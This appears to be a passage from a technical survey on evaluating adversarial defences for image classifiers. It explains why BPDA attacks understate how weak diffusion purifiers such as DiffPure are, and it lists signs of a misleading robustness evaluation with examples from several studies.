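Wang and colleagues explain why a common shortcut fails on diffusion purifiers. The simplest form of BPDA calculates the gradient as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged. This is a good approximation for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave most of the image's structure intact. Diffusion purifiers make larger changes, even to clean images, so the approximate gradient is often wrong.

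In one set of tests, BPDA attacks succeeded 54% to 82% of the time against blurring or JPEG compression, but only 15.8% of the time against DiffPure. An attack computed through a short, three-step diffusion purifier succeeded against DiffPure 63.6% of the time. A failed BPDA attack is therefore poor evidence that a diffusion purifier is robust. The same should be true of a purifier that deletes and refills blocks, because its output for a deleted block doesn't depend on the value the attacker sent.

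Wang and colleagues also found that purifiers rarely reverse a perturbation. They added random noise to images, purified them, and compared the results with the purified clean images. Few parts of the image came out the same. Many shifted in a consistent direction whichever way the noise had pushed them, and others still varied with the noise, which an attacker could exploit. The experiment doesn't measure how far the purified images are from the clean images themselves, so a defender who needs accurate features has to measure that separately.

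### Signs of a misleading evaluation

- The attack ignores the defence, as CoPur's targeted attack did.
- An attacker with more knowledge does worse. Attacking the classifier alone cut Hyperprior's accuracy to 48.8%, while using Hyperprior's own gradient had no effect.
- Accuracy barely falls as the limit rises. Hyperprior still scored 77.8% after 400 attack steps at 16/255, when the other compression models in that test had almost completely failed.
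- The gradient is inaccurate, as in the early tests of DiffPure.
- The test uses the same attack as training. Zhong and colleagues' first one-step classifier passed such a test and failed against a stronger attack.
- All the false values are extreme or easy to recognise. Adversarial training looked almost as good as CoPur under feature flipping, then failed under targeted attacks.
- Only one pattern appears in the main results. CoPur's main comparison corrupted only the last agent.
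- The average includes an undefended system. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary attacks succeeded 25.7% of the time and adaptive ones 80.4%. Without the undefended classifier, the averages are 16.5% and 79.5%, so the purifiers look better against ordinary attacks and the contrast is larger.
- The result is a ratio with no starting point, like RIP's 18-fold average improvement in robust accuracy.
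- The test is small or has no repeats. SAC's test of printed patches used 138 photographs, and Räber and colleagues didn't repeat their experiments with different random seeds.
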